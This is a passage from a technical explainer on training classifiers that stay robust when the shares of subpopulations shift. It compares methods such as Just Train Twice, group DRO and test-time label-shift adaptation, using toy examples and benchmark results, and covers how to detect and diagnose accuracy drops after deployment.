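| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 89.1% / 63.9% | 90.5% / 68.0% |

On CelebA, discarding outliers recovered most of the lost average accuracy and helped the worst group. The worst-off fraction that worked best was about 25%, although the smallest group made up only 0.8% of the data. This agrees with the small examples, in which a fraction close to the minority's true size leaves the model with nothing to learn.

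The discard rate has to stay low, because minority examples can have high loss just as outliers do. In the reversing-feature example, discarding the 1% of examples with the highest loss under the ordinary model removes about 7% of B's examples and 0.4% of A's. Discarding the top 10% removes 68% of B's. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at a discard rate of 0.5% and declined at higher rates.

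All these results depend on validation data with group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the settings and when to stop training. They tried several ways of choosing without the labels, such as taking the model with the lowest worst-off loss, and found none satisfactory.

### Training again on the mistakes

Just Train Twice uses the mistakes directly. Idrissi and colleagues describe its steps:

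1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Find the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, counting each of those mistakes several times.

They tried counting the mistakes between 4 and 100 times. In the two small examples, stopping early doesn't change which examples the first model gets wrong, and the four-cell formulas give the second model exactly:

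| Times each mistake counts | Reversing-feature: accuracy in A | In B | Separate-features: accuracy in A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 95% | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 or 6 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 50 or 100 | 5% | 95% | 10% | 50% |

Retraining repairs the reversing-feature model without group labels if each of the original model's mistakes is counted between 1.6 and 24 times. These mistakes are exactly the cases where the shortcut is wrong, so counting them more often weakens the shortcut and leaves the stable feature's weight unchanged. If they are counted more than 24 times, the retrained model predicts the opposite of the shortcut.

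In the separate-features example, no count in the table raises the worst group's accuracy above 50%. At a count of 5 or 6, the model switches from x₁ to x₂, which raises accuracy in B as much as it lowers it in A. Above 9, the mistakes outweigh the correct cases so much that the model predicts the opposite of x₁ for everyone. Even with perfect group labels, no single model could exceed 70% accuracy in both groups.

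The builders also need a way to choose the count. They can't rely on average accuracy on held-out data, because it favours the model that follows the shortcut.

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) criticise mistake-based methods for similar reasons. They found that these methods often place minority examples in the majority group, and then have to give the small group they identify a very large weight. That can strengthen other, milder shortcuts within the small group. They instead cluster the training examples by the network's outputs in the first few passes and sample more often from small clusters. They prove that these outputs separate the groups early in training if the majority is much larger and the shortcut is strong. These conditions fit the reversing-feature example much better than the separate-features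 one, where x₁ is uninformative in B.

### How much the validation labels matter

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They gave every method 50 random combinations of settings and five runs of each, and selected the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over the four datasets:

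| Method | Group labels in training | Selected with group labels | Selected without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

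Scores fell by between 10 and 24 points when the validation data had no group labels. Ordinary training and group DRO differed by only 7 points when both had those labels. Without the labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training.

Using group labels to select models also accounts for much of the apparent benefit of Just Train Twice. *ProME* collects figures from other papers in which the method's worst-group accuracy averages 79.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 59.1% for ordinary training. But the ordinary models in that comparison were selected without group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues used the labels to select models for both methods, the average gap on the same three datasets was less than one point.

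Class reweighting, which makes the two labels count equally, did surprisingly well for a simple method. It helps when the rare group has the rare label, as in CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, has the rarer hair colour. In both small examples the labels are equally common, so class reweighting would change nothing.

### What the methods of 2026 achieve

*ProME*, published in August 2026, trains the network without group labels but uses them heavily afterwards. After a short period of ordinary training, it measures how much closer each training example lies to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class. It then splits the examples at the median of this measure and trains the network further, with penalties that push it to perform equally well on both halves. The split is crude, because if the minority makes up 5% of the training examples, it can make up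 at most 10% of the lower half.

The researchers save the network at several points during training and refit the last layer of each version on group-balanced validation data. They keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy, which was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, an average of 87.0%. The published average for refitting the last layer of an ordinary network is 83.8%. Most of the 3.2-point advantage comes from CivilComments, and differences in procedure may explain part of the advantage because the earlier figures come from other papers.

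The inferred halves seem to contribute little to the final accuracy. On Waterbirds, four versions of the network training differed by 12.2 points before the last layer was refitted and by only 1.3 points afterwards. Accuracy was 90.7% without the penalties and 90.3% with them. Choosing among several saved networks mattered more on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3%. Both the refitting and the choice of network require the validation labels.

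Other methods need no group labels at any stage. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, from June 2026, builds a tree by sending the training examples that the network classifies correctly to an "easy" branch of their class and the rest to a "hard" branch. The network then learns to predict both the class and the branch, and the split can be repeated. The researchers decide how many splits to keep using the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups instead of the true groups.

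| Method | Group labels it needs | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| Tree of easy and hard branches | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| *ProME* | validation | 93.1% | 89.3% |

The tree closes most of the gap to group DRO on these datasets. On Waterbirds, it put 82% of the landbirds on water in the hard branch of their class. XRM, an older method, also does well without group labels. It trains two networks on separate halves of the data and infers the groups from the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half. *ProME* reports that XRM combined with group DRO averages 83.1% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.4% for group DRO with the true group labels.

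Labelled validation data are no longer necessary on the standard benchmarks, though the best results still use them. These benchmarks have strong shortcuts, which makes mistakes informative. The tree didn't help on a digit dataset whose minority was simply a rare digit. Its worst-group accuracy there was 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. According to the paper, the method fails when the minority's features are easy to learn, and a very unequal mix of classes can fill the hard branches with misrouted majority examples.

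### When the group labels are wrong

Builders who have group labels may not be able to trust them. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied training when a random fraction of the recorded attributes is wrong. For a simplified model with squared loss, they prove that as the error rate rises, reweighting and subsampling lose accuracy in the worst group at the same rate. At an error rate of 50%, neither is better than ordinary training.

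The errors matter because the majority is large. In the small examples, if 10% of the group labels are wrong, 9% of all examples are correctly recorded as B and another 9% are A examples recorded as B by mistake. Giving equal weight to the two recorded groups then gives the true B only 26% of the loss. For the reversing-feature example, the results are:

| Wrong group labels | True share of the loss for B | Shortcut's weight | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
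|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.584 | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 26% | 0.942 | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.382 | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 13% | 1.635 | 95% | 5% |

At a 20% error rate, the stable feature's weight of 1.386 is only just larger than the other feature's, and slightly more errors remove the entire benefit of balancing. In the separate-features example, even with only a few wrong labels, group A still contributes more than half of the loss, so the model follows x₁ whenever the features disagree.

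Stromberg and colleagues propose a method, RAD-UW, that ignores the recorded groups. It fits a logistic regression with a strong L1 penalty to a network's features, treats the examples this model misclassifies as the minority, and refits the last layer with those examples upweighted. The penalty should leave the first model with little except the shortcut, as it does in the reversing-feature example. On real data, worst-group accuracy with an L1 penalty in the first step was 83.5% on CelebA and 81.6% on CivilComments, compared with 68.4% and 51.2% with a ridge penalty.

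On CelebA, RAD-UW did better than reweighting and subsampling once 10% of the attribute labels were wrong. On MultiNLI, it matched them at 5% and did better at 10%. Wrong labels had little effect on Waterbirds, because the data used for refitting already contained equal numbers of each type of bird on each background, and random errors don't disturb that balance. When the labels were correct, ignoring them reduced performance only slightly on most of the datasets.

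RAD-UW still needs a held-out set with correct group labels to choose the penalties and the weight on misclassified examples. Errors in the class labels can also harm it, because a majority example with the wrong class label looks misclassified and receives the extra weight. Model builders who doubt their labels would do well to check both kinds by hand in the held-out set, which is far less work than correcting the training data.

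## Detecting and correcting a flip after deployment

After deployment, inputs are available immediately, but labels often arrive late. A lender sees an application today but may wait years to learn whether the borrower defaults. Operators therefore want to detect a flip from the inputs alone. If every record names its group, such as a hospital or region, they can count the records in each group. Otherwise they have to infer the groups' shares from the features, which works in one of the two small examples but not in the other.

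### What the features reveal

In the reversing-feature example, the stable feature and the shortcut agree in 77% of A's cases and 23% of B's. They therefore agree in 71.6% of all cases before the swap and 28.4% after it. Among 50 new cases, that means about 36 agreements before and 14 after, with a standard deviation of about 3 either way, so a full swap is hard to miss. The agreement rate also gives the new shares:

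A's share = (agreement rate − 0.23) / 0.54

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If A's share falls from 90% to 80%, the agreement rate drops by only 5.4 points, and an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level requires about 560 cases.

In the separate-features example, the swap doesn't change the inputs, so monitoring them can't detect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues more generally that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from them, whatever happens to the labels. In its tests of such changes, none of the monitoring measures moved. Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same inputs. Its average confidence stays at 86% while its accuracy falls to 54%. Collecting more unlabelled data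 doesn't help either. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a similar case in which no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which of two axes a classifier should use.

A few labels are enough, however, if they come from cases where x₁ and x₂ disagree. Among ten such cases, x₁ would be right about eight times before the swap and about twice after it. Cases where the two agree don't help, because their shared answer is equally reliable in both groups.

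### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even when a change is detectable from the inputs, they may not show how much accuracy has fallen. Accuracy is commonly estimated by the model's average confidence. In the reversing-feature example, average confidence drops from 86% to 71% after the swap, while accuracy drops to 14%.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy without labels, found that current methods fail on datasets where a strong link between the label and a misleading attribute creates the groups. They worked much better on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, whose groups have no such link. The two tests used different data, but the small example shows how a shortcut alone can cause the failure.

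Another approach is to look for disagreement between models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to detect harmful shifts while avoiding false alarms over harmless ones. In the reversing-feature example, the ordinary and balanced models disagree in 28.4% of cases before the swap and 71.6% after it. But in the separate-features example, a model that follows x₁ and one that follows x₂ disagree half the time both before and after the swap.

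All such methods depend on assumptions about what changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if those assumptions leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels. Suppose that in the reversing-feature example the groups' shares stay the same, but a software update starts recording the stable feature with its sign reversed. The features now agree in 28.4% of cases, as they do after a swap, but the ordinary model is still 86% accurate because it relies on the shortcut. Someone who mistook the fault for a flip and adapted the model would reduce its accuracy to 14%.

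*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) estimates accuracy by assuming that the label and only a few features shift together, while the distribution of the other features, given the label and those few features, stays the same. This assumption holds for the flip in the reversing-feature example, where the shortcut is the only feature that shifts, but not in the separate-features example, where the flip changes the reliability of both features.

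### Test-time label-shift adaptation

If the groups' contents haven't changed, the builders can correct the predictions without retraining. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, call their method test-time label-shift adaptation. It needs group labels in training but no labels of any kind in deployment:

1. Train a model to predict the label and the group together. Two labels and two groups give four combinations, such as "sick, from hospital B".
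2. Calibrate the model on held-out data, so that its probabilities match the observed frequencies.
3. Record each combination's share of the training data, and use these shares as the first estimate of the deployment shares.
4. For each deployment case, multiply the probability of every combination by its estimated deployment share divided by its training share. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
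5. Average these probabilities over all the deployment cases to get a new estimate of the shares.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the estimates settle. For each label, add up the final probabilities over the groups.

Steps 4 and 5 are a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for making estimates when some data is missing. In the reversing-feature example, the estimate of A's share starts at 90%, falls to 80%, 65% and 50% in the first three rounds, reaches 16% after ten and settles at 10%, at which point the adapted predictions are 86% accurate. In the separate-features example, the estimate stays at 90% because the inputs look exactly as they did in training.

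The method assumes that the distribution of features stays the same within each combination of label and group. This is weaker than assuming that nothing changes within each group, since it allows a disease to become more common within a hospital. Correcting only for label frequencies, as in ordinary label shift, would have no effect in either small example, because the two labels stay equally common.

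Sun and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST and on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. For the X-rays, they used logistic regression on 1,376 features from a pretrained network to detect fluid around the lungs, and treated the patient's sex as the group. Sex and disease were strongly linked in training, but across 21 test populations this link weakened, disappeared and then reversed.

The ordinary model ranked patients less and less accurately as the link changed, while the accuracy of models trained for balance stayed about the same. The adapted model matched the balanced models where the link disappeared and did better elsewhere. Results on Colored MNIST followed the same pattern, and the adapted model came closer to a model given the true shares when it had 512 unlabelled images instead of 64. In the reversing-feature example, the standard error of A's estimated share after the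 swap would be about 10 percentage points with 64 cases and 4 with 512.

The X-ray test was favourable in that the group was easy to infer. Logistic regression could identify a patient's sex from the same features with over 95% accuracy. Without calibration, the adapted model performed much worse than the one given the true shares, which suggests that calibration mainly improves the estimates of the shares.

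The benchmarks show a smaller benefit. These are average accuracies on the test data:

| Dataset | Largest group's share in training | In the test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Subsampling | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% | 49% | 95.9% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds | 73% | 39% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| MultiNLI | 49% | 49% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
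| CivilComments | 55% | 65% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

Adaptation beat ordinary training only on Waterbirds, the one dataset where the largest group's share fell sharply. It can also reduce accuracy for a group that remains rare. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.7% for the balanced version of the model and 51.3% after adaptation, because the method optimizes average accuracy on the deployment population.

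Sun and colleagues also tried filling in missing group labels with another model's predictions. With 94% of the training group labels missing, average accuracy fell by less than one point on three of the datasets and by nearly five on CivilComments. The validation data still had all their group labels.

### Later versions of the method

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, estimate how common the label is at each value of the group variables, instead of a share for every combination. Their method can therefore handle continuous variables, such as age, and several variables at once. During training they hide the group variables at random, so that the model can also make predictions when a hospital hasn't recorded them. On skin-cancer images and chest X-rays from several sites,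 the method did as well as or better than the alternatives they tried, which didn't include Sun and colleagues' method. It is still unclear how much unlabelled data a new site needs.

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* uses logistic regression and assumes that deployment records include the group. In its simulation, two combinations of label and group made up 80% of the training data and 20% of the deployment data. With 500 cases from each population, the unadapted model was 53.5% accurate and the adapted model 84.2%, compared with 85.3% for a model trained on deployment labels. On Waterbirds, the three accuracies were 73.8%, 90.7% and 93.6%. Refitting the model on training data reweighted by the estimated shares worked almost as well, with 84.1% accuracy in the simulation and 89.4% on Waterbirds. Recording the group also makes the shift easier to recover. With two groups, the shift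 can be recovered if the other features carry some information about the label within each group, as they do in the separate-features example.

Unlabelled deployment data can sometimes make up for a combination of label and group that is missing from the training data. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, consider training data with no waterbirds on water. If the deployment records include the background, photographs with a water background that don't resemble the training photographs of landbirds on water probably show the missing waterbirds. Estimating how many there are requires some kinds of image to occur only among the landbirds.

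*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a label-frequency estimator that consistently outperformed EM on two image datasets, though the tests involved only labels, not groups. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) takes a different route and reports average accuracy 4.54% higher than the next best method on Colored MNIST and 1.37% higher on Waterbirds. Sun and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind are designed for image networks and rely on rules of thumb instead of stated assumptions about the shift, so few carry over to logistic regression.

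### Adapting or staying balanced

In the reversing-feature example, refitting to the swapped shares means 86% accuracy if the swap lasts and 14% if it doesn't, against a steady 80% for the balanced model. If q is the probability that the swap lasts, refitting gives the higher expected accuracy when:

0.86q + 0.14(1 − q) > 0.80

Refitting is worthwhile only if q, the probability that the swap lasts, is above 91.7%, because refitting gains six points if the swap lasts and loses 66 if it doesn't. For log loss the break-even probability is 79%, so refitting is easier to justify for someone who needs good probability estimates.

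Accuracy changes linearly with the groups' shares, so expected accuracy depends only on A's expected share. Refitting is worthwhile when that share is below 16.7%, which is 100% minus the earlier 83.3% threshold. Builders who are unsure whether the swap will last can reweight to the expected share. If they think it has an 80% chance of lasting, A's expected share is 26%, and the refitted model relies on the stable feature, as the balanced model does.

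When the two groups keep trading places as the majority, the builders can refit the model after each swap. Until they do, the model still fits the old majority. Refitting beats the balanced model only if the average time between swaps is more than 12 times this delay. With a one-week delay, swaps must be more than 12 weeks apart on average.

Test-time adaptation largely avoids the delay because it estimates the shares from the same batch of cases it is predicting. It also tolerates estimation errors well in this example, since the predictions follow the stable feature and are 80% accurate whenever the estimate of A's share lies between 16.7% and 83.3%. With 64 cases and a true share of 10%, an estimate above 83.3% would be off by about seven standard errors. The greater danger is that the groups' contents have changed, as with the reversed recording. A balanced model would not protect against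 this, because it relies entirely on the stable feature and would be only 20% accurate.

In the separate-features example, refitting gains 16 points over the balanced model if the swap lasts and loses 16 if it doesn't, so refitting is the better choice if the swap is more likely than not to last. Adapting is much less risky here, but without recorded groups the builders need labels to detect a swap.

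### What to do when accuracy has dropped

A fall in accuracy can come from a change in the groups' shares, a change within the groups or both. Separating these causes takes labels from every group:

1. Count the recent cases in each group and compare the shares with those at launch.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, with about 200 cases per group where possible, and obtain their labels. Cases whose labels happen to arrive first may be unusual. Early loan defaults, for example, say little about borrowers who are still paying.
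3. Measure accuracy in each group, separately for "yes" and "no" cases, and compare it with the tests made before launch.
4. Split the overall change into two parts:

change in accuracy = sum of (change in share × accuracy at launch) + sum of (new share × change in accuracy)

The first sum is the effect of the new shares, as in Kim and colleagues' formula, and the second is the effect of changes within the groups.

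Take the earlier model with 92% accuracy in A and 62% in B, and suppose that A's share has fallen from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy has dropped from 89% to 66%, and the new samples show 90% accuracy in A and 50% in B. The change in shares accounts for 15 of the 23 lost points:

−0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 62 = −15

The changes within the groups account for the other eight:

0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−12) = −8

With 200 cases per group, the two-point fall in A could easily be due to chance. The 12-point fall in B is probably real, provided the launch test included a reasonably large number of B cases.

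For the part due to shares, the builders can reweight or adapt the model if their earlier tests showed that different weights would help. For the part due to changes within B, they need to find the cause, such as a new scanner or a coding error, and then fix it or collect new training data. Adapting the model first is risky because the method would treat B's changed inputs as evidence about the shares.

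When there are too many possible groups to check by hand, statistical tests can narrow the search. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the joint distribution of these marks and the patients' characteristics has changed. This can reveal a problem in a small group even when average accuracy looks stable, though gradual declines within a group remain hard to detect. The tests in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) look for any sufficiently large subgroup in which the model's performance has declined disproportionately, check whether the subgroup's inputs or outcomes shifted, and identify the variables that might explain the shift.

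A change within a recorded group can be a flip between smaller groups that nobody recorded. If hospital B has started treating mostly older patients, the model's accuracy there may fall even though it works as well as before for patients of any given age. Dividing B's labelled cases by age would show this, and the builders could then reweight by age instead of replacing B's training data.
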